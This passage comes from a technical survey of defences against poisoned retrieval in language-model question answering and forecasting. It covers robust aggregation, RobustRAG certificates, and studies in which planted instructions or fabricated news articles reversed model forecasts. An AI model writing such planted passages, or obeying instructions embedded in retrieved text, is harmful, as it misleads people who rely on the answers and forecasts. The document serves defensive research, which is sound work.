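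The formula assumes that a forecaster without evidence would say 0.5. In the example with five independent passages, the prior is 0.2 and the median is 0.33. Doubling the log-odds of 0.33 gives 0.2, which returns the forecast to the prior when it should move further away. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with a 30% prior for rain and two independent forecasts of 50%. The right combined forecast is 70%, but extremising away from 50% leaves the forecast at 50%.

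Moving the forecast away from the prior avoids this problem. The system subtracts the prior's log-odds from the median's, multiplies the difference by a, and adds the result to the prior's log-odds. For the five independent passages, a = 2 gives 0.5 and a = 5 gives the correct 0.89. A retrieval-augmented forecaster can use its no-retrieval forecast as the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden also extremise away from the prior, but they work with probabilities instead of log-odds. For five experts, their correction raises the guaranteed share of the possible improvement from 34% to 41%.

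The right extremising factor depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues find that forecasts need no extremising when they are based on identical information and a lot when they are based on entirely separate information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from a team working closely together need little extremising. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that the average should sometimes be made less extreme.

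No fixed factor applied to the mean forecast can suit both independent passages and reprints. Neyman and Roughgarden consider experts whose signals are either all the same or all independent, when whoever sets the factor doesn't know which. With five experts, no fixed factor can guarantee more than 56% of the possible improvement in both cases.

Extremising also widens an influence bound near 0.5, where many users set their thresholds. If planted text can move the median between 0.45 and 0.60, doubling the log-odds changes that interval to roughly 0.40 to 0.69, which is almost twice as wide.

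Extremising away from a low prior can make it much easier for a forecast to cross 50%. With a prior of 0.2 and a = 5, a median of 0.25 becomes a forecast slightly above 0.5. Suppose five mostly uninformative passages give 0.18, 0.20, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.33. One planted passage can raise the median from 0.20 to at most 0.22, but after extremising, that change raises the forecast from 0.20 to 0.31. The factor of 5 that recovers all the evidence from five independent passages also amplifies a small shift caused by an attacker.

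A designer could instead multiply the odds and let each passage at most double or halve them. Five independent passages that each double the odds would still raise a forecast from 0.2 to 0.89, and altering one of them could lower the result only to 0.67. But five passages that repeat a single false report would raise the forecast just as much, while the median of the five separate forecasts, with the same cap, would be 0.33. A rule that adds up evidence therefore needs more protection against copies than a median does.

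### Combining experts when some are dishonest

The research on extremising assumes that everyone reports honestly. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main setting, n experts forecast whether an event will happen. Each honest expert receives a signal and reports "high" or "low" accordingly. The honest experts share a prior and are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. Up to k′ of the experts are adversaries who know the outcome and all the honest reports, and can coordinate their reports.

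The aggregator turns the number of "high" reports into a probability. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret relative to an ideal forecaster who receives only the honest reports and knows how they are related. When they measure error as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k′ lowest and k′ highest reports.

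An example with nine experts, two of them adversaries, shows why. The prior is 0.5 and honest experts are right 80% of the time. If the event happens, the seven honest experts give 5.6 "high" reports on average. The adversaries do the most damage by reporting "low". With x "high" reports, where x is between 2 and 7, the trimmed mean is (x − 2)/5. Its average is therefore at least (5.6 − 2)/5 = 0.72, and its expected error is at most 0.28. This bound holds however the honest experts' errors are related, because (x − 2)/5 is linear in x and its average depends only on the average of x.

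To show that no other rule does better, Guo and Kong construct a case in which the aggregator always receives either two or seven "high" reports, whether or not the event happens. The honest reports alone would reveal the outcome, but the adversaries make the two outcomes look alike. Every rule has an average error of at least 0.28 in this case.

The result holds only if adversaries are a small enough share of the experts. In the example the limit is 37.5%, which allows at most three adversaries among nine experts. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 17%, which allows one. Above the limit, the best rule is to ignore the reports and always give the same answer. The designer also has to choose k′, the number of adversaries to plan for, well. In the example, planning for one adversary when there are two raises the worst-case error from 0.28 to 0.34.

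Absolute error is a poor measure for forecasting because it rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 gets a better expected score by reporting 1 than by reporting 0.7. For squared error, on which the Brier score is based, the best rule depends on the prior and on the experts' accuracy. A designer who knows neither does best by always answering 0.5, even without adversaries, and one who knows only the prior does best by reporting it.

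When the designer knows both, the best rule for squared error again follows a straight line, but it stops short of 0 and 1, staying between 0.28 and 0.72 in the example. If all nine experts report "high", the forecast is only 0.72, although a single expert known to be honest would justify 0.80. The range is this narrow because the honest experts might all be repeating the same mistake and the adversaries might be adding to it.

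#### When the experts report probabilities

Guo and Kong also prove negative results for experts who report probabilities. Suppose one honest expert knows the outcome and the others know nothing. The informed expert reports 1 or 0, the uninformed experts report 0.5, and a single adversary reports the opposite of the informed expert, so the aggregator receives the same list whether or not the event happens. The rule with the best worst case is then to always answer 0.5, however many honest experts there are.

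A forecaster faces nearly the same situation when one retrieved article has a genuine scoop and a planted article denies it. The median stays at the prior, and the proof implies that no other rule based only on the numbers can reliably do better. To use the scoop, a system needs other information, such as the reputation of the two sources.

A more general theorem relates the regret to S, the largest difference between the ideal forecasts for two sets of honest reports that differ in at most k′ places. S also accounts for how the pieces of evidence are related. For squared error, the worst-case regret is at most S² and at least αS²/4, where α is the smallest probability of any set of reports that can occur. Defending against adversaries therefore adds little error when a few reports should not change the forecast much, but it can add a lot when a single report should.

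### How far one model resembles a panel of experts

Forecasts that one model makes from separate passages fit some of these assumptions. They share a prior, because the model brings the same background knowledge to every passage. Guo and Kong allow any relation between errors, which covers reprints and articles that rely on the same source. Their coordinated adversaries also resemble an attacker who writes all the planted passages. But nobody who attacks a real forecast knows the outcome for certain, so the theory is too pessimistic in this respect.

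The assumption of equal accuracy fits less well. One passage may settle the question while another only mentions the topic, and the system usually doesn't know in advance which is which. The forecasts are also probabilities rather than reports of "high" or "low", so they are closer to the setting of the negative results. A designer could reduce each forecast to whether it is above or below the no-retrieval forecast, but then 0.34 and 0.95 would count the same.

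The forecasts also share the model's mistakes. If a model overestimates how often governments meet their deadlines, it may make that error with every passage, and the median will contain it too. Guo and Kong's theorem allows for shared errors, but it takes each expert's accuracy as given and doesn't make the shared error smaller. Extremising makes it larger. If the right answer is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 for every passage, doubling the log-odds raises the forecast to 0.69.

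The argument that forecasters hold back assumes that each one knows other evidence exists and allows for it, so it may not carry over to language models either. A model that has to answer from one dramatic article may instead give too extreme a forecast. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best value of *a* was below 1, which they attribute to initial forecasts that were too extreme. A designer therefore has to estimate *a* from the model's own forecasts on resolved questions rather than from studies of people.

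Guo and Kong tested their rules on near-copies of one model. They trained 100 image classifiers of the same design, each on 20,000 images drawn at random from the same 50,000, and added adversaries. When the adversaries always opposed the honest majority, the rule for squared error did best, and a majority vote came close. The plain average did much worse as the number of adversaries grew. Each classifier could recognise most images alone, with an average accuracy of around 85%, whereas a model that reads one news article often lacks the evidence to answer the question. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a vote or median would work in forecasting.

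### Larger groups

Reading passages together in groups recovers part of the lost evidence. Suppose the prior probability is 0.2, nine independent passages each double the odds, and the model correctly weighs the evidence within each group. The table shows the median of the group forecasts and how far planted passages in different groups can move it.

| Group size (ω) | Groups | Clean median | One planted passage | Two planted passages |
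|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0 to 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Groups of three double the clean forecast and still withstand one planted passage, but not two. Groups of four do worse under attack because nine passages split into two groups of four and a single leftover passage, which has much less evidence. The intervals are unusually narrow because every passage in this example is equally informative.

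Reading passages in larger groups can also help with reprints. A model that reads two copies of a wire story together can detect the shared wording and count the evidence once, which a formula that only combines the probabilities from each copy can't do.

Small groups help much less with complementary evidence. If a system divides nine passages at random into groups of three, the passage with the fuel tax rule and the passage with the May price share a group only a quarter of the time. Even then, the forecast from that group is close to 1, the other two forecasts are 0.3, and the median is 0.3. A mean would rise to about 0.53, but a planted passage could raise it just as far. Reading every possible pair doesn't solve the problem, because only one of the 36 pairs contains both passages.

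The system could instead let a group abstain when essential information is missing. A model that has read only the rule can detect that the May price is missing, and if two groups abstain, the third determines the forecast. But a planted passage that appears to settle the question could then determine the forecast too.

Some questions need more than two pieces of evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden use secret sharing, a method from cryptography, to construct a case in which any r pieces of evidence reveal the answer and any r − 1 reveal nothing. Suppose there are five passages and r is equally likely to be any whole number from one to five. Forecasts made from each passage separately would then all equal the prior in four cases out of five. Reading two passages together would reveal the answer in two cases out of five, and only reading all five together would always reveal it.

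### Splitting the question

A system could also divide the question into sub-questions and answer each one from each passage separately. It would take a vote or median of the answers to each sub-question, then combine the results into a forecast. Halawi and colleagues' forecaster already writes sub-questions, but it uses them only to search for articles, which it then reads together.

For the fuel tax, one sub-question would be what triggers an increase, and another would be what the average price was in May. When given a passage about only the rule or only the price, the model would abstain on the other sub-question. The final prompt would contain both answers, so the model could connect them at that step without reading any of the passages.

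If every sub-question has a bound, the final forecast can have one too. Suppose a bill has to pass a committee and then a full vote, and planted passages can move the probability of the first between 0.6 and 0.8 and the probability that it then passes the second between 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that the bill passes both is the product, so it stays between 0.30 and 0.56. When the sub-answers are words, the range comes from running the final prompt on every combination that the certificates allow.

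Each sub-question has fewer relevant passages than the whole question, so it has fewer benign answers to outvote a planted one. If only one article gives the May price, a planted article with a different price produces a tie.

The system also has to choose which sub-questions to research, and the most useful ones often come from the passages themselves. Few people would think to look up May's petrol price before reading the rule. A planted passage that invents a rule could therefore make the system search for an irrelevant fact. This would be harder if the system acted on a rule only when several passages reported it, but the system would then miss any genuine rule that only one article mentions.

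## Tests on question answering: certified accuracy, attacks and running time

Most tests of isolate-then-aggregate use factual questions with known answers, which makes accuracy and attack success easy to score. Xiang and colleagues first tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, which has quiz questions about recent news, and had it write 50 biographies. They used RealtimeQA both with multiple-choice options and with short free answers. Google Search supplied ten passages per question (k = 10). Each passage had its own prompt (ω = 1), and the certificates allowed for one added passage (k′ = 1).

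The results are a first demonstration that certificates for generated text are possible. The models tested were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current ones, so certified accuracy with a current model could be quite different. The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a measured 38% has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Each cell in the table gives the defended system's accuracy without an attack, followed by its certified accuracy. The system used voting for multiple-choice questions and keyword counting for the other tasks. The figures for biographies are grades out of 100.

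| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% / 71% | 78% / 69% | 76% / 70% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% / 38% | 64% / 34% | 56% / 38% |
| Natural Questions | 61% / 26% | 56% / 31% | 54% / 37% |
| Biographies | 65 / 47 | 62 / 46 | 59 / 24 |

When the system added up next-word probabilities instead of counting keywords, the two smaller models reached a certified accuracy of 31% to 37% on RealtimeQA's short answers and 29% to 36% on Natural Questions.

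Requiring a certificate lowers accuracy by about 10 points on multiple-choice questions but by 17 to 35 points on short-answer questions. One reason is that in multiple choice, every passage supporting an option adds to the same count, whatever its wording, and a lead of two votes is enough for a certificate against one added passage. The model is also given the options, so a passage that only hints at the answer can still produce a vote. With short answers, passages that agree may produce different words, and the certificate fails if any combination of words that the attacker could let through leads to a wrong answer.

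The two smaller models lost little accuracy on the question-answering tasks when they read passages separately. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-2 scored 79% on multiple choice, 61% on short answers and 57% on Natural Questions, all within three points of its scores with the defence. Mistral scored 69% on RealtimeQA's short answers with an ordinary prompt, 71% with keyword counting and 62% with summed probabilities. GPT-3.5 dropped further on the same questions, from 65% to 56%. Most of these questions ask for one fact that a single page can state in full, which favours reading passages separately.

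Biographies draw on many facts, and keyword counting lowered GPT-3.5's grade on them from 77 to 59. Summing probabilities preserved more of the text. With a low margin η, this method lowered Llama-2's grade only from 72 to 71, but the certified grade, estimated from a sample of the possible answers, was only about 39.

The certified accuracy reported for the keyword method may be slightly too high. Xiang and colleagues give α = 0.2 for short answers in their main experiments, but α = 0.3 in an appendix that repeats the same certified figures. With α = 0.2, new words from a planted passage are filtered out only if at least five benign passages produce an answer, compared with three for α = 0.3. The procedure as written doesn't check for this minimum, so some questions may have been certified without support from the proof.

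Certified accuracy is lower if the attacker can alter a passage instead of adding one. With Mistral and keyword counting, it fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA's short answers and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. With summed probabilities, it fell from 37% to 23% and from 29% to 13% on the same two datasets.

### Attack success with and without the defence

Xiang and colleagues also ran two kinds of attack, each with one planted passage. The passage contained either an instruction to give a particular wrong answer or false information supporting that answer. With an ordinary prompt, the instruction succeeded on 66% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, and the false information succeeded on 14% to 80%. With RobustRAG, neither attack succeeded on more than 15%.

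With Mistral on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions, planted instructions reduced the ordinary system's accuracy to 5%, while the system with keyword counting still scored 72%. Its certified accuracy was 38%, so if the certificates are valid, its accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

A lower attack success rate doesn't always mean more correct answers. On the same questions, false information led GPT-3.5 with an ordinary prompt to give the attacker's answer 32% of the time, and RobustRAG reduced this to 5%. But accuracy under attack was 52% with and without the defence. The attack lowered the ordinary system's accuracy by about 14 points and RobustRAG's by only about five, but reading the passages separately had already lowered RobustRAG's accuracy by nine.

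No attack on the biographies succeeded against RobustRAG, while 44% to 100% succeeded against an ordinary prompt. An attack counted as successful if the biography contained one particular false phrase, so these rates exclude other damage, such as missing facts, which the certified grades do allow for.

### Group size, number of passages and planted passages

The seven-point loss for Mistral with summed probabilities disappeared when the system read passages in groups of three. Certified accuracy fell as the groups grew, because larger groups produce fewer answers and a planted passage controls one of them. With groups of three, ten passages produce only four answers, but certified accuracy was still above zero.

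Xiang and colleagues also varied the number of passages, k, from 2 to 20. Both clean and certified accuracy rose with k, but the gains were smaller beyond ten passages because lower-ranked search results add less relevant information. Retrieving more passages therefore can't by itself make up for a shortage of good sources.

Certified accuracy falls steadily as the number of planted passages rises, and it reaches zero when the certificate has to allow for five out of ten. For a vote, this is because five benign votes can't produce a lead greater than five. More than half of the multiple-choice questions still had a certificate against three planted passages, so the correct option must have led by at least four votes among the seven highest-ranked passages on those questions.

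For keyword counting, raising the thresholds α and β increased certified accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

With summed probabilities, a larger margin η makes the system rely more on words that the model predicts without any passage. This sometimes improved certified accuracy against several planted passages on Natural Questions, but not on RealtimeQA. The model's own knowledge helps little with questions about recent news, like those in RealtimeQA. Without retrieval, Mistral could answer only 8% of them, compared with 30% of those in Natural Questions.

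### Running time

Using Mistral on a single A100 graphics processor, Xiang and colleagues found that prompting with each passage separately took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary prompt. Ten separate prompts take less than ten times as long as one prompt with ten passages because each is much shorter and the system can run them in parallel.

Much of the extra time comes from processing the same text in every prompt. With one worked example in the prompt, an ordinary answer took 0.44 seconds, summing probabilities took 0.51 and keyword counting took 1.22. With four examples, the times were 0.46, 1.32 and 1.68 seconds. The ordinary system processes the examples once, while the other two methods process them ten times, in separate prompts. Keyword counting also needs a final prompt after the separate answers.

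Other researchers measured larger delays. Quan and colleagues reported 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question for RobustRAG, five to seven times as long as an ordinary prompt. In tests by Tan and colleagues, keyword counting took about 26 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for their own method. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which proposes a rival defence that filters passages by how much attention the model gives them, puts the computation required at k times that of an ordinary prompt. This is true of the number of prompts but not of the running times above. Differences in hardware, prompt length and the number of prompts run at once could explain much of the disagreement.

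### Tests by other researchers

Some of the best evidence for keyword counting comes from *Through the Stealth Lens*, which proposes a competing filter. Attacks succeeded less often against keyword counting than against the filter in 23 of 30 comparisons, and their average success rate against keyword counting was about 4%. Applying the filter before counting keywords gave higher accuracy and fewer successful attacks than keyword counting alone in all 18 comparisons.

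Shen and colleagues placed one false passage at different ranks. With ten passages, moving it from first to last place changed the ordinary system's score by up to 28 points but RobustRAG's by less than four. RobustRAG's score was about as stable with 50 passages. Keyword counting ignores the order of the passages, so an attacker whose passage is already in the list gains little from changing its rank.

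In more recent tests, Quan and colleagues found where the method fails. They used three kinds of attack on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, planting one passage among ten. The table gives the range of their results.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary prompt | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Attack success, ordinary prompt | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 77–86% | 76–87% | 24–52% | 3–13% |
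| Natural Questions | 69–78% | 63–67% | 29–57% | 6–18% |
| HotpotQA | 71–76% | 55–57% | 49–65% | 19–40% |

HotpotQA is the hardest of the three for RobustRAG because its questions require facts from more than one source. Clean accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, as expected when no prompt contains all the necessary facts.

The keyword threshold may also explain why more attacks succeeded on HotpotQA. If a question needs two facts, many passages can't answer it alone, so the model abstains on them. With α = 0.3, the threshold is below one when three or fewer passages lead to an answer, so a single planted answer is enough to put the attacker's word into the final prompt. With α = 0.2, a single planted answer is enough when five or fewer passages lead to an answer. Quan and colleagues did not test this explanation. In their HotpotQA results with Llama 3.1 8B, RobustRAG scored 55% without an attack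 and 64% to 68% with one, for no obvious reason.

Results can differ a lot between models. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG's keyword counting on eight passages, with about 20% of them planted in the attacks. With Mistral-7B, it scored slightly higher than an ordinary prompt on all three datasets when nothing was planted, and it kept nearly all of that accuracy under attack. With Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points when nothing was planted. Under attack on MS MARCO, Vicuna gave the attacker's answer only 7% of the time, but its accuracy was 40%, barely above the 35% it reached with an ordinary prompt.

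These comparisons may put RobustRAG at a disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using separate validation questions and ten passages from Google. Tan and colleagues ran it with its default settings on eight passages, and they warn that their results may differ from the original results. Researchers also have little reason to tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

### Wrong answers that the defence introduces

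A defence can block the attacker's answer on some questions but cause the system to give it on others. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, counted both effects by comparing results on each question with and without the defence. They tested 100 questions from each of two datasets, using Llama-3-8B, five retrieved passages and a version of keyword counting they adapted from RobustRAG's published code.

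With one planted passage and no defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses on HotpotQA. Keyword counting removed it from 15 of these but introduced it in 15 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have suggested a benefit. On Natural Questions, keyword counting reduced the total from 64 to 42.

The short list of passages may be part of the problem. If the adapted version kept α at 0.2, the threshold for five answers would be one, and every word would reach the final prompt. With α = 0.3, a word would need two mentions if all five passages led to answers, but only one if two or more led to abstentions. A test with five passages is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works with ten.

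Counting responses that contain the attacker's answer can also exaggerate the damage, because a response may mention a claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong therefore had another model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, the keyword-counting defence reduced the number of endorsements from 42 to 20. On HotpotQA, there was no sign of an improvement. In a comparison between keyword counting and another defence, TrustRAG, responses with keyword counting endorsed the attacker's answer on 38% of the 79 questions with clear verdicts. Without a defence, the rate was 35% of all 100 questions.

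The scoring rule can change which defence looks better. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, left the attacker's answer in 46 responses, more than keyword counting did. But the judge found that only seven of those responses endorsed the answer, compared with 20 for keyword counting. TrustRAG often mentions a false claim while questioning it. Keyword counting puts isolated words in the final prompt, without any indication that a passage's claim was doubtful.

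Dahal and Xiong planted five passages for each question, enough to fill the whole list of retrieved passages, a case no certificate covers. Among questions with clear verdicts, the judge found that the output of keyword counting supported the attacker's answer in 57% of those from Natural Questions and 71% of those from HotpotQA.

### Stronger attacks and scarce evidence

Most of these tests reuse attacks designed for undefended systems. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) presents a more effective attack that needs only one planted document. A defence modelled on RobustRAG lowered the attack's success rate to 43% of targets on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO, but the test did not measure how much the defence reduced clean accuracy. The attack also reused documents written without this defence in mind, so documents written specifically to defeat it might succeed more often.

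A success rate of 43% is consistent with the certificates. On Natural Questions, Xiang and colleagues certified at most 37% of the answers, so an attacker could have succeeded on any of the others without violating a proof. Their attacks succeeded on no more than 12% of those questions. The 43% rate could be higher because the attack was stronger, the test conditions were different, or both.

The amount of good evidence also affects how well an attack works. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences, including RobustRAG. Defences that change the prompts or the retrieval process worked well against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, but gave limited protection against attacks that promote a particular wrong answer.

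Without any defence, adding more documents with the correct answer to each archive cut the success rate of one attack on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. A more carefully optimised attack still succeeded half the time, down from 88%. The extra documents helped partly by keeping planted ones out of the search results. A defence that works well on a question with dozens of good sources may therefore do much worse on one with two or three.

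### What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out

These tests score each answer as right or wrong, or grade a biography. None measures how far a planted passage moves a probability. Suppose a planted passage raises the estimated chance of a merger from 0.20 to 0.45. A test that checks only the yes-or-no answer would record no effect, because both probabilities are below 0.5, but it would count a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 as a successful attack.

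Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a system is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Two systems that give the same answers get the same score, even if one is 55% confident in each answer and the other is 99% confident. Keyword counting may keep the right name but lose the qualifications in the passages that a forecaster would need to choose between 55% and 99%.

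The test questions also differ from forecasting questions. For most of them, at least one page in the archive or on the web already states the answer, so several passages can independently give the same name or date. No page yet states the result of next month's vote, and honest articles can support quite different probabilities. The high certified accuracy for multiple choice depends on passages agreeing on one option, and these tests provide no evidence of how closely forecasts from separate news articles would agree.

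## Tests on forecasting systems: planted news, clean accuracy and cost

Two studies from 2026 planted false news in the archives of forecasting systems and tried a version of isolate-then-aggregate as a defence. Lu and Zhang used small open models and made one forecast from each article. Zhang and Stadie used commercial models from 2026, split the archive into parts and made one forecast from each part. Both report a reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts opposed to the attacker's direction that end up on the attacker's side. For a probability, the sides are above and below 50%.

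### Fake articles and small models

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with human forecasters. Only 15% of the events had happened. Their archive held 17.4 million English news articles from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. To avoid leaking outcomes, they searched only articles that Common Crawl had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The articles' publication dates were too unreliable to use for this, ranging from 1995 to 2029.

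A model with seven billion parameters wrote the fake articles in eight journalistic formats, such as a breaking report or an expert roundtable. Its instructions prohibited any mention of forecasting or the question, and nobody tuned the text to the search tool. The search still retrieved 84% of the planted articles. The forecaster's relevance check gave them an average of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. Real news rarely addresses a forecasting question as directly as text written to do so.

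When the forecaster read everything in one prompt, one article arguing for "yes" reversed 56% of the forecasts that had favored "no". Five articles reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. On whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, five fake articles raised the forecast from 0.15 to 0.95. Naming a major news agency as the publisher instead of an obscure website made almost no difference.

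Part of this effect came from adding articles of any kind. As a control, Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles per question, which raised 30% of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 to above it. The one-sided content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points.

### One forecast per article

The defended system made one forecast from each article that passed the relevance check and one without any article, then took the median. The table compares the defended system with the ordinary one. The shift is the average change in the probability towards the attacker's side.

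| Planted articles | One prompt: reversal rate | One prompt: shift | Separate forecasts: reversal rate | Separate forecasts: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for "yes" | 56% | 0.13 | 18% | 0.03 |
| Five, for "yes" | 74% | 0.22 | 52% | 0.13 |
| Five, against the clean forecast | 69% | 0.29 | 40% | 0.13 |

Lu and Zhang treat the 18% as noise because 12% to 13% of forecasts change sides between two runs without an attack. But 18% is slightly higher than that. Their confidence intervals for the undefended system imply about 250 eligible questions, which gives the 18% a margin of error of about five points, so a small real effect is possible.

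With five planted articles, the attacker usually controlled a narrow majority of the roughly seven forecasts. In the undefended system, about four of the five planted articles passed the relevance check. On questions where fewer passed, the middle forecast was still benign, which may be why the defence helped at all. To outnumber five planted forecasts, the system would have needed five relevant genuine articles as well as the forecast made without an article.

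Lu and Zhang did not repeat the balanced-article control on the defended system, so some of the remaining 52% may come from adding articles rather than from what the articles claimed.

### Why the clean score improved

Without an attack, separate forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, although reading passages separately normally loses information. Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to an optimism bias in these small models, whose average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five. Every article about a possible event apparently raised the probability the models gave it, and this effect can't build up when each prompt contains only one article.

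But the same model scored 0.159 with no retrieval. Answering 0.15 to every question would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074.

Retrieval worsened the mean Brier score almost entirely by raising the average forecast further above the share of events that happened. The score equals the squared difference between those two numbers plus the variance of the individual errors. With all the retrieved passages in one prompt, the average forecast was 0.49 and the share of events was 0.15, so the squared difference was 0.34² ≈ 0.116. Without retrieval, the average forecast was 0.33 and the squared difference was 0.032. The variance was almost the same, at 0.134 with retrieval and 0.127 without.

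Separate forecasts reduce this bias but don't remove it, because all but one of the prompts still contain an article that can raise the forecast. If the rest of the score stayed at about 0.13, a score of 0.222 would correspond to an average forecast of about 0.45, still three times the true share.

On these questions, almost anything that lowers the forecasts improves the score. Five fake articles arguing for "no" improved the ordinary system's score from 0.250 to 0.217, while the defence improved it to 0.222. The defence's gain is therefore poor evidence that models forecast better when they read articles separately.

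It is also unlikely to carry over to stronger systems, which benefit from search. Alur and colleagues found that search improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114 on ForecastBench, and from 0.361 to 0.100 on 64 live market questions that closed soon afterwards.

### Fake articles and 2026 models

Zhang and Stadie attacked forecasts on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about politics, sports and economic releases. They built an archive of genuine news for each of nine two-week periods in 2026, with about 2,900 to 4,500 passages per archive, and tested models from five companies.

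A fake article placed first among five passages reversed 82% of the opposed stock forecasts and 74% of the opposed market forecasts. The rate was 88% for politics and 83% for economic releases, but only 51% for sports. Running the stock forecaster again without a fake article reversed 17%.

They also counted how many decisions changed. A decision is "up", "down" or, if the predicted return is too small to act on, "no call". The fabricated article changed 64% of stock decisions, and a genuine article in the same position changed 22%.

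The models were poor at telling fabricated articles from genuine passages when they saw only one at a time. Four of them, tested this way, flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. A model forecasting in isolation can't make this kind of comparison, because its prompt contains only one passage or a small group.

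The fake article hardly changed how often the stock forecaster predicted the right direction, which was 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. When the article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The attacker guessed right about half the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and someone who monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

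Zhang and Stadie also planted pairs of articles that argued for opposite directions, expecting the model to become more cautious. Instead, the share of "no call" forecasts on 41 stock questions fell from 68% to 31%, as it did with one fake article. The forecast followed whichever article the model gave more weight, and swapping their order could change a predicted rise into a predicted fall. If each article had gone to a different isolated run, the two runs' forecasts would have been at opposite ends of the list and largely offset each other in the median.

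### Many searches without isolation

Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, replacing live web search with a search of the frozen archive. Both systems average many runs but don't isolate their sources.

On stock questions, both systems found the fake article about 90% of the time, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once. The table gives the reversal rates when each system searched for itself.

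| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

The equal rates for stocks have different causes. The single-search forecaster rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were random changes in forecasts close to zero, whereas the AIA Forecaster usually found the article.

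Averaging the agents' forecasts gave little protection. With the fake article in the context, the decision changed in 60% of single forecasts, 39% of individual AIA agents' forecasts and 34% of final AIA forecasts. Most of the reduction came at the level of the individual agent, which read about 22 passages instead of five, so the fake was a smaller part of the evidence. The model mattered more than the system. With Grok 4.20, the fake article reversed more than 90% of the forecasts it opposed in both systems.

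The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did not correct this. In 29% of the runs with the article placed in the context, the supervisor noted in its reasoning that the event had only one source or was missing from other coverage, but it was rarely confident enough to replace the average. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the fake article.

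Real forecasting systems have a similar structure. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe xAI's entry as the average of eight forecasts made with access to web search and the social network X. Another company, Cassi, retrieves articles, makes forecasts with several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce the final probability. Neither description mentions keeping sources separate.

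These systems are among the best available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks Cassi's system first among AI entries. It also reports that entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Switching from a mean to a median would barely affect these systems' accuracy. For ten AIA agents with unrestricted search, Alur and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for a trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. A single forecast scored 0.1182. Using a supervisor improved the score to 0.1125, so replacing it with a median would worsen the score by about 0.001. Any loss of accuracy from isolation would come mainly from restricting what each agent can read, which these figures don't measure.

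### Splitting the archive into eight parts

In the partitioned retrieval that Zhang and Stadie tested, a hash function assigns each passage to one of eight parts by turning its identifier into an effectively random number from one to eight. Each run reads the five best passages from its part together, so it can connect facts from different passages if they are in the same part.

They tested this defence on stock questions only, with three of the five models.

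| Test | Undefended system | Reversal rate, undefended | Reversal rate, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article placed in the context | Eight runs, all with the article | 82% | 14% |
| System's own search | Eight runs on the full archive | 20% | 15% |
| System's own search, ForecastBench stocks | One forecast | 22% | 14% |

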